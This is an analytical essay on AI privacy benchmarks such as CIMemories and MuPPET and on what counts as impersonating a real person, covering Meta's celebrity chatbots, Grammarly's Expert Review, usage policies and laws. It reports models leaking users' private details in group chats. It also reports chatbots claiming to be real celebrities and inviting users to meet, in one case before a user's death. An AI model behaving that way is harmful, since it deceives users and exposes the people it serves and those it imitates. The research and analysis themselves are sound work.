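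Mireshghallah and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between the two scores. Instructions to be more careful made GPT-5 leave out necessary details along with private ones. But the table shows that the trade-off varies between models, since GPT-5 and Qwen-3 score almost the same on completeness but differ by 44 points on violations.

They also report that GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% with five attempts at each. Part of this rise comes from the counting method, which keeps an attribute on the list once it has leaked, so the rate can never fall. Small chances add up, as they do with repeated attempts at extraction. A constant 0.1% chance per response becomes about 18% over 200 responses, so the rate would rise even if GPT-5's behavior stayed the same. The cumulative rate is still the right one for Mara, because a single disclosure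 of her kidney disease to her head teacher is enough to harm her.

The CIMemories data also has practical problems. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) used a different benchmark for its main experiments, partly because many CIMemories attributes make sense only in combination and a large part of the released data has empty labels. Some of the empty labels may be the ambiguous cases that the benchmark deliberately leaves out.

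#### MuPPET and the group chat

Everyone in a group chat can see what an assistant says there. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) created 562 fictional workplace chats in which an assistant speaks for one employee. It has notes from that employee's earlier private conversations, which mix sensitive facts with useful ones. Each chat ends with a reasonable question from a colleague. If a colleague asked whether Mara could run first-aid training on Thursday, when she has a scan, a good answer would say that she isn't free without mentioning the scan, which would be a leak.

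With no special instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked in 39.1% of chats and GPT-5.5 in 49.0%. Five smaller open-weight models leaked in 58% to 69%. This is a problem for people who run a small model on their own computer to protect their privacy, because the model can still leak their data in the messages it sends.

To measure the effect of the group, Ruzzetti and colleagues ran matching versions in which only one coworker would read the answer. Both versions included a note specifying who should not receive the sensitive information. Gemini's leak rate was 9.9% with one reader and 23.5% with a group, and GPT-5.5's was 14.2% and 26.7%. Six of the seven models did worse in groups, and the exception, Llama 3.1 8B, did badly in both.

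The strictest privacy instruction brought both Gemini and GPT-5.5 down to about 9%. But the share of GPT-5.5's answers that used any helpful information from the notes fell from 82.0% to 65.8%.

Ruzzetti and colleagues also asked the models simpler questions about the same chats, such as who was present, who already knew the secret and whether the group should hear it. Small Llama models often lost track of who was in the conversation. The strongest models revealed the secret in many cases where they had answered all the simpler questions correctly, much as GPT-4 had done in ConfAIde three years earlier.

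### Secrecy, need and law in place of norms

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that research on language models uses the terms of contextual integrity without applying the theory. They reduce the theory to four tenets and check nine works against each. Their survey includes ConfAIde but predates CIMemories and MuPPET.

**Privacy is the appropriate flow of information.** They find that eight of the nine works measure something other than appropriate flow, such as whether secrets leak, whether an agent shares more than its task needs, or whether a flow complies with a law. The difference matters in ordinary cases. Suppose a neighbour drove Mara to hospital and fed her cat while she was there, and Mara's sister asks an assistant to write a note thanking the neighbour for feeding the cat. A test of data minimisation would count any mention of the hospital as a violation, because the note doesn't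 need it, but few people would object, because the neighbour already knows.

MuPPET is open to the same criticism. It counts any disclosure of the sensitive fact as a leak, because the employee has given no explicit permission. In a real staff group, half the members might already know that Mara is ill because they signed her get-well card.

Newer designs do better here. CIMemories penalises a model for leaving out necessary facts, so a model can't do well just by withholding information. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated conversations in which one model holds private information and another tries to get it, sometimes with a right to it. The models shared information with rightful recipients who needed it, but also with recipients who weren't entitled to it.

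**Appropriate flows follow norms.** Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that all nine works fail this tenet because they use a substitute for norms. Some use laws, but photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Others use surveys, which record what individuals prefer. Even if a majority preferred that doctors never report infections to anyone, the norm would still require reporting.

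CIMemories has the same problem. It labels information by prompting GPT-5, in each role, to identify what "you would not want to share", so the labels are the simulated preferences of three imaginary people.

Seven of the nine works specify all five parameters of a flow. ConfAIde doesn't, because its second level uses a template that mentions only the information type, the person or body collecting it, and the purpose. The template came from an earlier survey by Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum, who deliberately left out the other parameters to keep the questions readable. The shortcut is understandable, since Nissenbaum invented the theory and took it too, but it makes the labels less precise.

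**Norms need to be legitimate.** None of the nine works applies or mentions Nissenbaum's test of legitimacy, and three explicitly leave the question of legitimacy out of scope. Nobody can hold an ethical inquiry for each of several thousand test cases, but benchmark writers could apply Nissenbaum's test once to each norm and then use the norm in many cases. A benchmark with 49 kinds of task might need a few dozen such decisions.

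Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also criticise the experiments. Language models may change their answers when a question is reworded slightly or its options are reordered. Several of the works averaged repeated answers to an identical question, but none checked for either effect. If a model calls the hospital's message to the head teacher "somewhat unacceptable" but approves it when "completely acceptable" is listed first, neither answer is strong evidence of how well the model understands medical confidentiality.

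They accept that these faults don't make the earlier work obsolete. They mainly demand that researchers who measure leaks or legal compliance describe their results as measures of those things.

### Does privacy bias avoid these faults?

The current version of *Privacy Bias in Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2026) defines privacy bias as how appropriate a model rates a flow of information to be. The privacy bias delta is the difference between the model's rating and the expected one.

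An earlier version, *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models* (2024), describes the method in detail. The researchers gave the model a description of a flow with all five parameters, such as a fitness tracker sending its owner's heart rate to a doctor in an emergency, and asked it to rate the flow on a five-point scale. For open models, they used 11 wordings of each question and three orders of the options, making 33 variants. They discarded the flow unless most variants produced the same rating.

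This largely fixes the problems with missing parameters and unstable wording. However, if a chatbot gives inconsistent answers about Mara's diagnosis, the filter removes those cases from the results, even though the chatbot will keep giving such answers to users.

The measure doesn't establish what the norms are either. Calculating the delta requires an expected rating, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu took theirs from ConfAIde's survey answers. A year later they criticised others for using such answers in place of norms. They acknowledged in a footnote that identifying society's real norms remains an open research problem. They had no expected ratings for a larger set of 6,912 flows involving household devices, so they described the models' answers without scoring them.

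They also treat an average delta close to zero as a sign that a model agrees well with people, but positive and negative differences cancel out. A model that is one point too lenient about employers and one point too strict about doctors would have an average delta of zero despite being wrong about both.

The ratings may not be very stable either. In 2024, the researchers reported that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini consistently rated flows unacceptable when the data would be used for advertising or stored indefinitely. In their summary of the 2026 version, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu report that the model rated such flows somewhat or strongly acceptable. OpenAI may have updated the model since then, or the researchers may have changed their procedure. Either way, a developer who had chosen the model because of the earlier result would have been misled.

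A more basic limitation is that the method records a model's judgments about disclosures, which may not match its behavior. ConfAIde and MuPPET both found models that correctly judged a disclosure inappropriate when asked and then made it anyway. Privacy bias could still be useful for auditing, its stated purpose, since a model that judges it acceptable to tell Mara's employer about her illness is unlikely to withhold that information.

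### The case for imperfect labels

The benchmarks have a reasonable defence. Mireshghallah and colleagues agree that people differ about privacy, so they dropped every case where the simulated people disagreed. They wanted to study the more egregious violations, and we don't need a careful inquiry into norms to see that a landlord has no use for the date of a licence suspension. They also cite earlier findings that models' privacy labels tend to match people's or be more cautious.

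It would be hard to do much better at that scale. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) calls contextual integrity "a distant ideal" and finds that attempts to apply it tend to fix the norms in advance, using legal codes, crowdsourced answers or the researchers' own judgment. A test with debatable labels can still show that one model leaks twice as much as another.

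The unanimity is the weak point, because GPT-5 played all three simulated people. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, found that models agree with themselves and with one another far more than people do. Three roles played by one model may therefore agree about a case that would divide three real people. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and may have had an advantage on labels it wrote itself.

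Clear labels make progress possible. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small open model to make these decisions and kept its CIMemories violation rate below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% before training. The violation rate means little without the completeness score, since a model that reveals nothing has no violations. Still, a drop this large makes it doubtful that leaks from memory are a fundamental limitation of current models.

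### Whose norms should count

Wu and colleagues tested how much people agree by showing 94 Americans fictional tasks that involved private information, along with GPT-5's responses. At least five people rated each of the 90 responses. Overall agreement was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu stress the difference between norms and personal preferences. If norms are shared and preferences are individual, people should agree much more about norms. Wu and colleagues asked about both and found only slightly more agreement about norms. At least one person gave a different rating in 88% of the tasks when the question was about privacy norms, and in 95% when it was about the person's own preferences.

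These figures overstate the disagreement. They count it as a difference when one person answers "mostly" and four answer "completely", and in 78% of the ratings people judged that the response mostly or completely respected privacy norms. But some of the disagreements were real. When GPT-5 included children's names in a message to a childcare support network, three people considered it a violation and two considered it acceptable because the names were relevant. When it put a temporary password in an email, two people had no objection and the others did. A benchmark would have to give each of these cases a single label.

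An assistant also can't easily work out what a particular user would want. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) collected 1,000 real people's answers to questions about sharing data with AI systems, then gave nine models a description of each person and asked them to predict that person's answers. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time. That is better than guessing, since most of the questions had four or five possible answers, but it is not accurate enough for an assistant to decide on Mara's behalf. People's stated attitudes to privacy were often not the best guide to their answers, which is another problem for labels based on Westin's three types.

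Norms also differ between countries, and all the participants in Wu and colleagues' study lived in one country. In Norway, residents can look up what a neighbour earned, and the neighbour can see who looked. Many British people would be appalled that their neighbours could look up their earnings, but might be reassured that they could see who had done so. Families in some cultures expect a doctor to tell relatives about a serious diagnosis before the patient, while elsewhere a doctor could lose their licence for it. Ruzzetti and colleagues warn that findings from MuPPET's English-language office chats may not apply to other languages and settings, and the same is true of most of this research.

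An assistant could take its norms from several sources. It could follow the majority, but Nissenbaum warns that norms can reflect "the oppressive victories of some interests over others". It could follow the law, but the law leaves out most of what friends and colleagues owe one another. It could follow the subject's wishes, but then a senator could veto any mention of an embarrassing vote. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu favour deliberation among researchers, officials and industry, which might produce defensible norms for hospitals but is unlikely to cover staff-room gossip. It also leaves out people like Mara unless patients are invited.

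The subject's wishes seem the best place to start when judging a disclosure to the wrong person, since she bears most of the harm. If Mara wants her head teacher to know about her illness, the norm against telling employers has served its purpose and needn't stop her. But the clinic can't keep her illness from the receptionist who has to book her treatment, even if she wants it to. The assistant also often won't know her wishes, particularly when somebody else is using it.

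### Judging by what happens afterwards

Mireshghallah, who co-wrote ConfAIde and CIMemories, thinks fixed rules are the wrong approach. She complains that nearly all companies want to have a privacy expert write hard-coded rules and then train a model to follow them, applying the same standards to everyone. She would judge a disclosure by its long-term social, educational and financial outcomes for different people.

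In one of her examples, a woman had an abortion and paid for it herself to keep it off the record. Her assistant knows this and is negotiating with her insurer about an unrelated bill. Mentioning the expense might win some sympathy and a lower price, but it would put the abortion on record with the insurer, with possibly catastrophic consequences. In another example, a worker discovers that a colleague has been slacking. Telling the boss would earn the worker some credit today but lose the colleague's trust for years.

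The five parameters miss part of what matters in both examples. They describe a single flow, while the harm in the insurance case comes from what the insurer may do with the information later. Thinking about outcomes also encourages an assistant to consider how much detail to give. Mara's head teacher can plan just as well after hearing "a medical appointment" as "a kidney scan", and the vaguer answer does much less damage if the head teacher passes it on.

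The two approaches overlap, because Nissenbaum's test of legitimacy also considers who gains and who loses. She applies it to norms and new practices, whereas Mireshghallah wants the consequences considered for each disclosure. Philosophers similarly disagree about whether to judge individual acts by their results or to follow the rules that would have the best results overall. A standard argument for rules is that people predict results poorly and too easily persuade themselves that an exception is justified.

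Prediction is a serious difficulty for assistants too. Nobody scoring a test today can check a forecast of Mara's insurance premiums in five years. Mireshghallah accepts this and calls privacy "non-verifiable", unlike mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer. She reports that models have improved enormously on tests of those subjects while their scores on ConfAIde's hardest level have barely changed, and concludes that scaling won't solve the problem. But ConfAIde's hardest level has fixed answers, since everyone agrees that Alice shouldn't hear about her party. Poor scores there are evidence that models fail at cases that have clear right answers.

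Judging a disclosure by its outcome can also excuse too much. Suppose an assistant tells Mara's head teacher about her kidney disease, and the head teacher is kind about it and tells nobody. Judged by its results, the disclosure did no harm and may have done some good, but Mara could still reasonably feel betrayed by the assistant. If the assistant counts benefits to everyone, it could even decide to tell the head teacher on purpose, because 300 pupils would have a better-prepared school and only one nurse would be upset.

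To predict what a disclosure would do to Mara, the assistant would need to know about her insurance, her savings, her contract and how she gets on with the head teacher. It would hold all of this in its memory, and in CIMemories, GPT-5's violation rate rose steadily as its memory included more facts that it was supposed to withhold.

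## What counts as impersonating a real person

A message can wrong Mara without disclosing anything about her. Suppose the parents at her school receive this email: "Please reply with your child's full name and date of birth so that I can update the vaccination records. Mara Lind, school nurse." If a swindler sent it, nearly everyone would call it impersonation. In its simplest sense, impersonation means presenting words or acts as coming from a particular real person who did not produce them. But that definition also covers a school secretary who typed the same email at Mara's request, and a novelist who writes a speech for Napoleon.

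Rule-writers narrow the definition of impersonation by adding conditions, such as an identifiable target, words attributed to that person, an audience that believes the attribution, a lack of consent, an intent to deceive, or resulting harm. Each condition helps keep the rule from applying too broadly, but most also exclude cases it should cover.

### What each condition excludes

Requiring an identifiable target excludes invented people. In 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a company whose users create and talk to chatbot characters, over bots that posed as medical professionals. According to LegalReader, one bot falsely claimed to be licensed to practise medicine in the state and gave a false licence number. That could badly mislead a patient, but the bot wasn't imitating any particular doctor. Without the target requirement, impersonation would cover every lie about who is speaking,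 and a rule meant to protect people like Mara would mostly apply to cases where no real person was imitated.

Someone can impersonate a person without using their real name. "Your school nurse" identifies Mara to the parents, and the moderator's pseudonym identifies her to everyone on the forum. The man she banned could therefore impersonate her there without knowing who she is.

The attribution condition separates impersonation from style imitation, which is writing in a particular person's manner. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, the technology journalist Casey Newton points out that a chatbot will "edit this the way Casey Newton would" without asking his permission. If the user then publishes the result under their own name, they haven't attributed any of it to Newton. Without the attribution condition, a rule against impersonation would cover this case, as well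 as any writer who learned from another.

Attribution comes in degrees, though, from a signature to a phrase like "inspired by". It may also come from something other than the model's text. The vaccination email is attributed to Mara even without a signature if the sender's address displays her name.

If impersonation requires an audience to believe the attribution, novels and most parody don't count. It makes more sense to ask whether readers are likely to believe it than whether anyone did, because a forged email is still impersonation if a spam filter catches it. The answer depends on which readers are considered. If a swindler writes to 500 parents under someone else's name and 490 see through it, a test based on the average parent would not count this as impersonation, even though ten families handed over their children's details.

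If impersonation requires a lack of consent, the secretary is not impersonating Mara, because she has Mara's permission. But that permission covers only what Mara agreed to. Mara may have approved a note about forms without approving advice on whether a child with an allergy should have the vaccine. Someone can also impersonate Mara with her full consent. If she pays a colleague to take an online nursing exam in her name, the colleague is impersonating her even though she agreed to it.

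Requiring intent would excuse accidents, such as the secretary asking a chatbot for a sample letter, getting one signed "Mara Lind" because her name was on the template, and sending it by mistake. It would also help a company that designs a misleading product and then says it never meant to mislead anyone. Requiring harm would excuse a colleague's birthday prank, but also the swindler if the head teacher spotted the email in time. A tester also couldn't label a model's response until the parents' replies showed whether it had caused harm.

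### One email, two senders

The same email about vaccination records is a draft if Mara asked an assistant to write it and a tool for fraud if a stranger did. A careless swindler might reveal the fraud by also asking for a sender address that looks almost like the school's, but a careful one would ask only for the email.

A rule against writing in a real person's name would stop swindlers, but it would also stop nearly everyone who uses an assistant to write email, because emails usually end with the sender's name.

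Even a model that knew what the user intended might not know how its words will appear to readers. OpenAI's Model Spec notes that in products developers build on its models, the assistant can't tell how its messages relate to what the end user sees. One developer might display the email under a banner that reads "training exercise: spot the scam", and another might display it under Mara's photograph with no explanation. Users can also copy a reply without its label. A test that scores only the model's text would score all of these cases the same.

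### The person imitated and the person deceived

Mara and the parents have different complaints about the swindler. The parents were led to believe something false about who was asking for their children's details. Mara lost control of her name, and may have to face angry parents on Monday. The two wrongs often occur together, but either can occur without the other:

| | Readers know what they are reading | Readers are misled |
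|---|---|---|
| **Mara agreed** | A labelled chatbot, which she set up, answers routine questions in her style | A colleague takes an online exam in her name |
| **Mara didn't agree** | A labelled "Nurse Mara" companion flirts with strangers | A swindler emails the parents in her name |

Labeling "Nurse Mara" as artificial can keep strangers from mistaking it for the real Mara, but it doesn't mean that Mara has agreed to be imitated.

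In 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* reported that Meta's platforms carried dozens of such bots. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two Taylor Swift bots labelled as parodies. Meta said the employee's bots were for product testing, though people had interacted with them more than 10 million times. Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation", but its spokesman said the celebrity characters were acceptable if they were labelled as parodies.

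Some of the bots had no "parody" label. The bots also often sent messages that contradicted the labels, claiming to be the real stars and inviting a test user to meet them. One of the Swift bots suggested meeting at the singer's home in Nashville. A small label does little to help a user in a long, affectionate conversation with a character that keeps contradicting it.

Even if the labels had worked perfectly and every user had known that the bots were artificial, the celebrities would still have had reason to object. The bots made sexual advances under their names, and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA warned that users who become attached to an imitation could be a danger to the real person, since stars already have to worry about stalkers. A stalker can know that he is talking to software. *Meta's AI Chatbots Impersonate Celebrities and Generate Sexualized Content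 Without Consent* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, counts the case as an incident because the bots used people's likenesses without their consent, which is a reason that applies even if no one was fooled.

A celebrity's consent doesn't protect users, either. Reuters had also reported on a 76-year-old man with cognitive problems who died after a fall while travelling to New York at the invitation of a Meta chatbot. The bot was a variant of a persona that Meta had created with Kendall Jenner, but whatever she had agreed to didn't stop him from setting out to visit somebody who didn't exist.

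Giving the person imitated a complaint of their own could threaten political satire. If Taylor Swift can object to a labelled bot that nobody mistakes for her, a senator can presumably object to an equally obvious parody, and satire would need permission from the people it mocks. One reply is that satire makes a point about the senator, whereas the companion bots only borrowed a famous person's appeal. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, draws a similar line in discussing California's law, which has exceptions for material used to create something entirely new. He doubted that the bots qualified, because they simply used the stars' images.

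That reply seems right, but it makes the rule harder to apply. An annotator can check for a label, but deciding whether an imitation comments on its target or merely exploits her requires judging the imitation's purpose, and some imitations do both.

### Satire, ghostwriting and the dead

Parody is easiest to justify when its target is powerful. A spoof speech in which a senator praises potholes relies on readers getting the joke, and a few who see it out of context may not. When the target is a private person, labeling something as parody does much less to show that it is acceptable. Suppose some parents circulate a newsletter in which "Nurse Lind" bans birthday cake. One issue is a mild joke about a vaccination campaign, but a new issue every week for a year is bullying, even though each is clearly marked as parody and would mislead no one.

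The simplest definition of impersonation is too broad because it includes ghostwriting, which most people accept even though the person named didn't write the words. Listeners know that senators employ speechwriters, so they take a speech to mean that the senator stands behind it, and they are right if she approved the text. In the exam, by contrast, the examiner falsely believes that Mara answered the questions herself.

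So the deception lies in a false belief about the person's part in producing the text, and how large a part readers expect depends on the kind of text. They expect little personal involvement in a form letter but much more in a condolence letter, so a friend might feel cheated to learn that a chatbot wrote Mara's. Consent removes Mara's own complaint in every case, but it makes the readers' belief true only in cases like the secretary's email, not in the exam.

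An assistant that answers Mara's email may or may not be impersonating her. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents customised for a user from agents, often called digital twins, that replicate the user's voice and reasoning. They imagine a twin that replies to emails as its owner would, "with recipients none the wiser", and people who knew one of the researchers did sometimes mistake a twin for the real person.

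If Mara reads each draft before sending it, this is ghostwriting. If the twin replies by itself, a parent might ask whether a child with a nut allergy can eat a particular snack, and the twin might answer yes in Mara's name. Mara authorised the twin, so she has no complaint about the use of her name, but the parent would believe that a nurse had considered the question. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires consumer-facing chatbots, and agents that communicate directly with outside users, to disclose that they are AI. Disclosure would work in this case, because the parent would know to phone the school.

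A twin can also affect a third group, the people Mara exchanged messages with, because the conversations used to build it include their messages. Wellyanto and colleagues report that when one commercial assistant connected to users' message archives, the strongest public objection was on behalf of the users' correspondents, who had never agreed to it.

A chatbot that imitates a dead person can mislead readers about what that person thought or wrote, though it usually deceives nobody about who is speaking. If a chatbot answers questions as David Hume, who died in 1776, readers may believe he held an opinion the chatbot made up, or a student may quote an invented sentence as his. An editor can largely prevent this by marking which sentences come from Hume's books.

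The same format is much worse when the subject is alive. In 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* advertised the first interview with the former racing driver Michael Schumacher on its cover. The interview imitated him only in text, and readers had to open the magazine to learn that a chatbot had written the answers. The publisher apologised and dismissed the editor.

When the person imitated is a dead relative, only the family can still be asked about it. Wellyanto and colleagues mention a chatbot that lets grandchildren seek someone's advice long after the person has died. If Mara's grandfather set one up himself and everybody knows what it is, it is hard to find anyone who is wronged. By contrast, Fortune (2025) reported on a mother who was suing Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had died by suicide minutes after talking to one of its bots. She discovered that the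 platform was hosting bots based on him. This was cruel to her even if nobody mistook them for the boy. Yet a rule that considers only whether readers are deceived and whether the person imitated consented would not cover the harm to her. Letting the family decide would help her, but families disagree, and a bot that comforts one sibling may be unbearable to another.

### Advice under a living author's name

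In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly launched Expert Review, which gave paying users AI-generated written comments under the names of real people, from Stephen King to what Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* calls "more obscure academics". Some were dead, and none appears to have given permission. The journalist Julia Angwin sued Grammarly's parent company, Superhuman, over the feature on 11 March 2026.

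According to the complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), the tool displayed the message "finding experts to review your piece", followed by "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". Her name appeared next to comments such as "Sharpen the opening", and clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion "inspired" by the expert. These are allegations, but Newton tried the tool and describes much the same thing, including a comment with Kara Swisher's name beside it that was nothing like the advice she gives him.

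Whether this was impersonation depends on which conditions the rule includes. The targets were identifiable and hadn't agreed. The attribution was ambiguous because "inspired by" describes an influence, but a name beside a comment normally identifies its writer. The complaint alleges that Superhuman structured the tool to make customers believe the experts were involved in the feedback or associated with it. Newton found a disclaimer that denied any affiliation or endorsement, but it was a few hundred words down a support page, where few users would have seen it.

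The possible harm to Angwin is fairly concrete. The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* reports that one suggestion under her name was to add an anecdote about a fictional person, which she said "could end my career as a journalist". According to the complaint, a user who took bad advice and got a poor grade might also blame her.

A prominent label, such as "AI-generated: Julia Angwin has not seen this", would have removed most of that risk, but Angwin would still have had no say over a company's use of her reputation to sell $12 subscriptions. Superhuman first responded to criticism by letting experts opt out by email, which treats silence as consent and helps only people who know their names are being used. Angwin found out from another journalist's report. The company later ended the feature and apologised, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

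Newton asks whether Expert Review was really worse than an ordinary chatbot, which will also edit in his style without paying him or giving a disclaimer. He thinks it was, because Grammarly chose the names and sold them as a feature, but he admits that the distinction is "narrower than I'd like it to be". It still assigns responsibility sensibly. A user who asks a chatbot what Newton would say supplies the name and knows that Newton isn't involved, whereas Expert Review's users had to work out what a name supplied by the company meant.

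However, the distinction isn't visible in the model's output, since both products could reply "Sharpen the opening". *Whose Voice Is It Anyway?* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026) says the risk is also about how a product "attributes that output to real people". A benchmark that scored the comments without the surrounding screen would detect no violation, because the comments alone are bland writing advice.

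### What OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit

Both companies' rules protect the person deceived more clearly than the person imitated. Anthropic's current policy, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, bars users from impersonating real people or organisations "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin". It exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". The policy therefore bars the swindler's email but allows the secretary's, which misleads nobody about its origin.

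The impersonation rule doesn't mention consent, so a "Nurse Mara" companion that is clearly labelled as fiction would seem to comply with it. Other parts of the policy could still prohibit the companion, such as the bans on sexual content, harassment and breaking the law. The items under the policy's heading about "Identity Rights" cover private data and building profiles, but not using someone's name. Anthropic is more explicit about elections, where it bars content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or official, including made-up statements and endorsements.

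OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, list "impersonation" after deceit, fraud, scams and spam but don't define it. The neighbouring words suggest that OpenAI has deception in mind, but an annotator would have to guess whether the labelled companion counts. A separate rule bars the use of someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". An imitation breaks that rule only if it is both unauthorised and potentially confusing, so an effective label would be enough to comply. OpenAI's examples of a likeness are a photorealistic image and a voice, and it is unclear whether a name above a paragraph also counts.

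### Which laws cover plain text

American state law lets people who are imitated sue without having to show deception. Under California's right of publicity, as the *Angwin* complaint sets it out, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant used her identity, appropriated her name or likeness to its own advantage, lacked her consent and injured her. New York makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, portrait or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, contrasts the right of publicity with copyright, which concerns whether a company copied someone's creative work. The difference matters to Angwin because a suggestion such as "Sharpen the opening" need not copy anything she wrote.

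Newer rules differ in scope and legal status. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has had a rule against impersonating governments and businesses since April 2024. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency duties that apply from 2 August 2026, although the European Commission proposed in 2025 to give existing systems longer to meet one of them. Members of the US Congress introduced the NO FAKES bill in 2024 and again in 2025, and the Authors Guild still described it as a proposal in March 2026. Denmark's government proposed a right comparable to the one in the NO FAKES bill in 2025, through an amendment to copyright law that it planned to bring into force on 31 March 2026.

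| Rule | Whose identity | Must it mislead? | Does consent matter? | Plain text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, impersonation | Real people and organisations | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| OpenAI, likeness | Anyone's | It must be able to confuse | Yes | Unclear |
| California and New York publicity rights | Anyone's; in New York's statute, the living | No | Yes | Yes, if the use is commercial |
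| FTC rule | Governments, businesses and their staff | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| AI Act, deepfake duty | Existing people, among other things | It must falsely appear authentic | No | No |
| NO FAKES bill | Anyone's voice or visual likeness | No, but it must be highly realistic | Yes | No |
| Danish proposal | Anyone's appearance or voice | No, but it must be realistic | Yes | No |

The FTC rule covers false claims to be an employee of a business or a government body. If Mara worked at an American school, the rule could cover a scam that used her position to sell parents something, but it would not cover a message to her sister that begins "It's Mara, I've lost my phone." In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, and to companies that supply the means of impersonation when they know or have reason to know how people will use them. It had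 not adopted the extension by the end of 2025. Other laws against fraud would still apply to the message, but they don't single out impersonation.

Article 50 is about whether people know they are dealing with AI, not whose words they are reading. The act's definition of a deepfake covers images, audio and video, but not text. A separate disclosure duty applies to AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A website that published an AI-generated statement on vaccine safety signed by Mara could meet this duty by stating that AI generated the text, while leaving her name on it. The banned man, posting a forgery for his own satisfaction, would have no duty to label it, since the act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

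The NO FAKES bill and the Danish proposal focus on protecting the person imitated. Both would require consent for realistic imitations, with exceptions for uses such as parody, and would protect people for a period after their death. The 2024 version of NO FAKES also ruled out disclaimers as a defence, which makes sense if the wrong is to the person imitated. Neither would have helped Angwin, because Expert Review used her name but not her face or voice.

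The Authors Guild has urged Congress to expressly protect authors' names. That would cover Expert Review, but a name is harder to protect than a face. A realistic video of Angwin giving advice is clearly an imitation, while her name also appears in reviews of her books, quotations and news reports about her lawsuit. A law protecting names would have to distinguish text that only mentions a person from text presented as coming from them, and phrases like "inspired by Julia Angwin" fall somewhere in between.

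## Measuring how well models imitate individuals

Whether an imitation of Mara counts as impersonation depends partly on her consent and on what readers believe. Most experiments measure only how good an imitation is, and they do so in three ways. Some compare the imitation's writing style with the person's own. In others, people who know the person try to distinguish the imitation from the person. In the rest, researchers put the same questions to a person and their digital twin and check how closely the answers agree.

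These measures can give quite different results for the same model. A chatbot that starts its messages with "Right, everyone" and signs off "Take care, M." might sound exactly like Mara but misstate her views on packed lunches. A twin built from questionnaires might reproduce her views accurately but write in a formal, impersonal style.

### Distance between writing styles

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models on 100 people who had written product reviews on Amazon. They gave a model three of one person's reviews and asked it to write a new one, 600 to 900 words long, about a different kind of product. They used a simple prompt and a more detailed one that described what to imitate and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases.

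They scored the results with an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers. This one gives similar lists to texts by the same author. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the cosine distance between two texts depends on the angle between their arrows A and B:

cosine distance = 1 − (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

Real lists are long, but suppose the program gives one of Mara's newsletters just two numbers, (4, 3), and an imitation (5, 0). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 4 × 5 + 3 × 0 = 20. Both arrows have a length of 5, so the fraction is 20/(5 × 5), or 0.8, and the distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

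Whether 0.2 is close depends on how much people's own writing varies. Gupta and Ishihara measured thousands of pairs of real reviews and found an average distance of 0.1967 when the same person had written both and 0.3713 when different people had. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance was below 0.2648, the threshold that best separated the two groups. The imitation of Mara would pass, but one with the numbers (0, 5) would be at a distance of 0.4 and fail.

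| Model | Successful imitations | Sentences copied exactly (simple request) | Sentences copied exactly (detailed request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |

Gemini 3 Pro had far lower distances than the other models, but it copied whole sentences from the sample reviews, even when told not to, so its distances don't show that it had learned how anyone writes. In one case it reused a reviewer's sentence about a kitchen appliance and changed little except the brand name. People do repeat themselves, so Gupta and Ishihara also compared each author's reviews with one another. They found 58 identical sentences across all 100 authors, and Gemini's total was about twelve times as high.

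Copying a person's old sentences is a flaw in a test of style, but it may help a forger, at least when those sentences fit the new message. If a swindler has three of Mara's old emails and the model pastes in her real sign-off and her usual line about head lice, the message looks more like hers. The other five models mostly repeated the authors' phrases less than the authors did, which may be part of the reason they failed.

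The test was also fairly generous. Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 most consistent writers out of 2,144, and the models generally did better with more consistent writers. The chosen writers' own reviews were only 0.1313 apart on average, so an imitation could pass at a distance of 0.25 from the samples, nearly twice that average. Even so, five of the six models almost always failed. The models date from the winter of 2025–26, and newer ones may do better.

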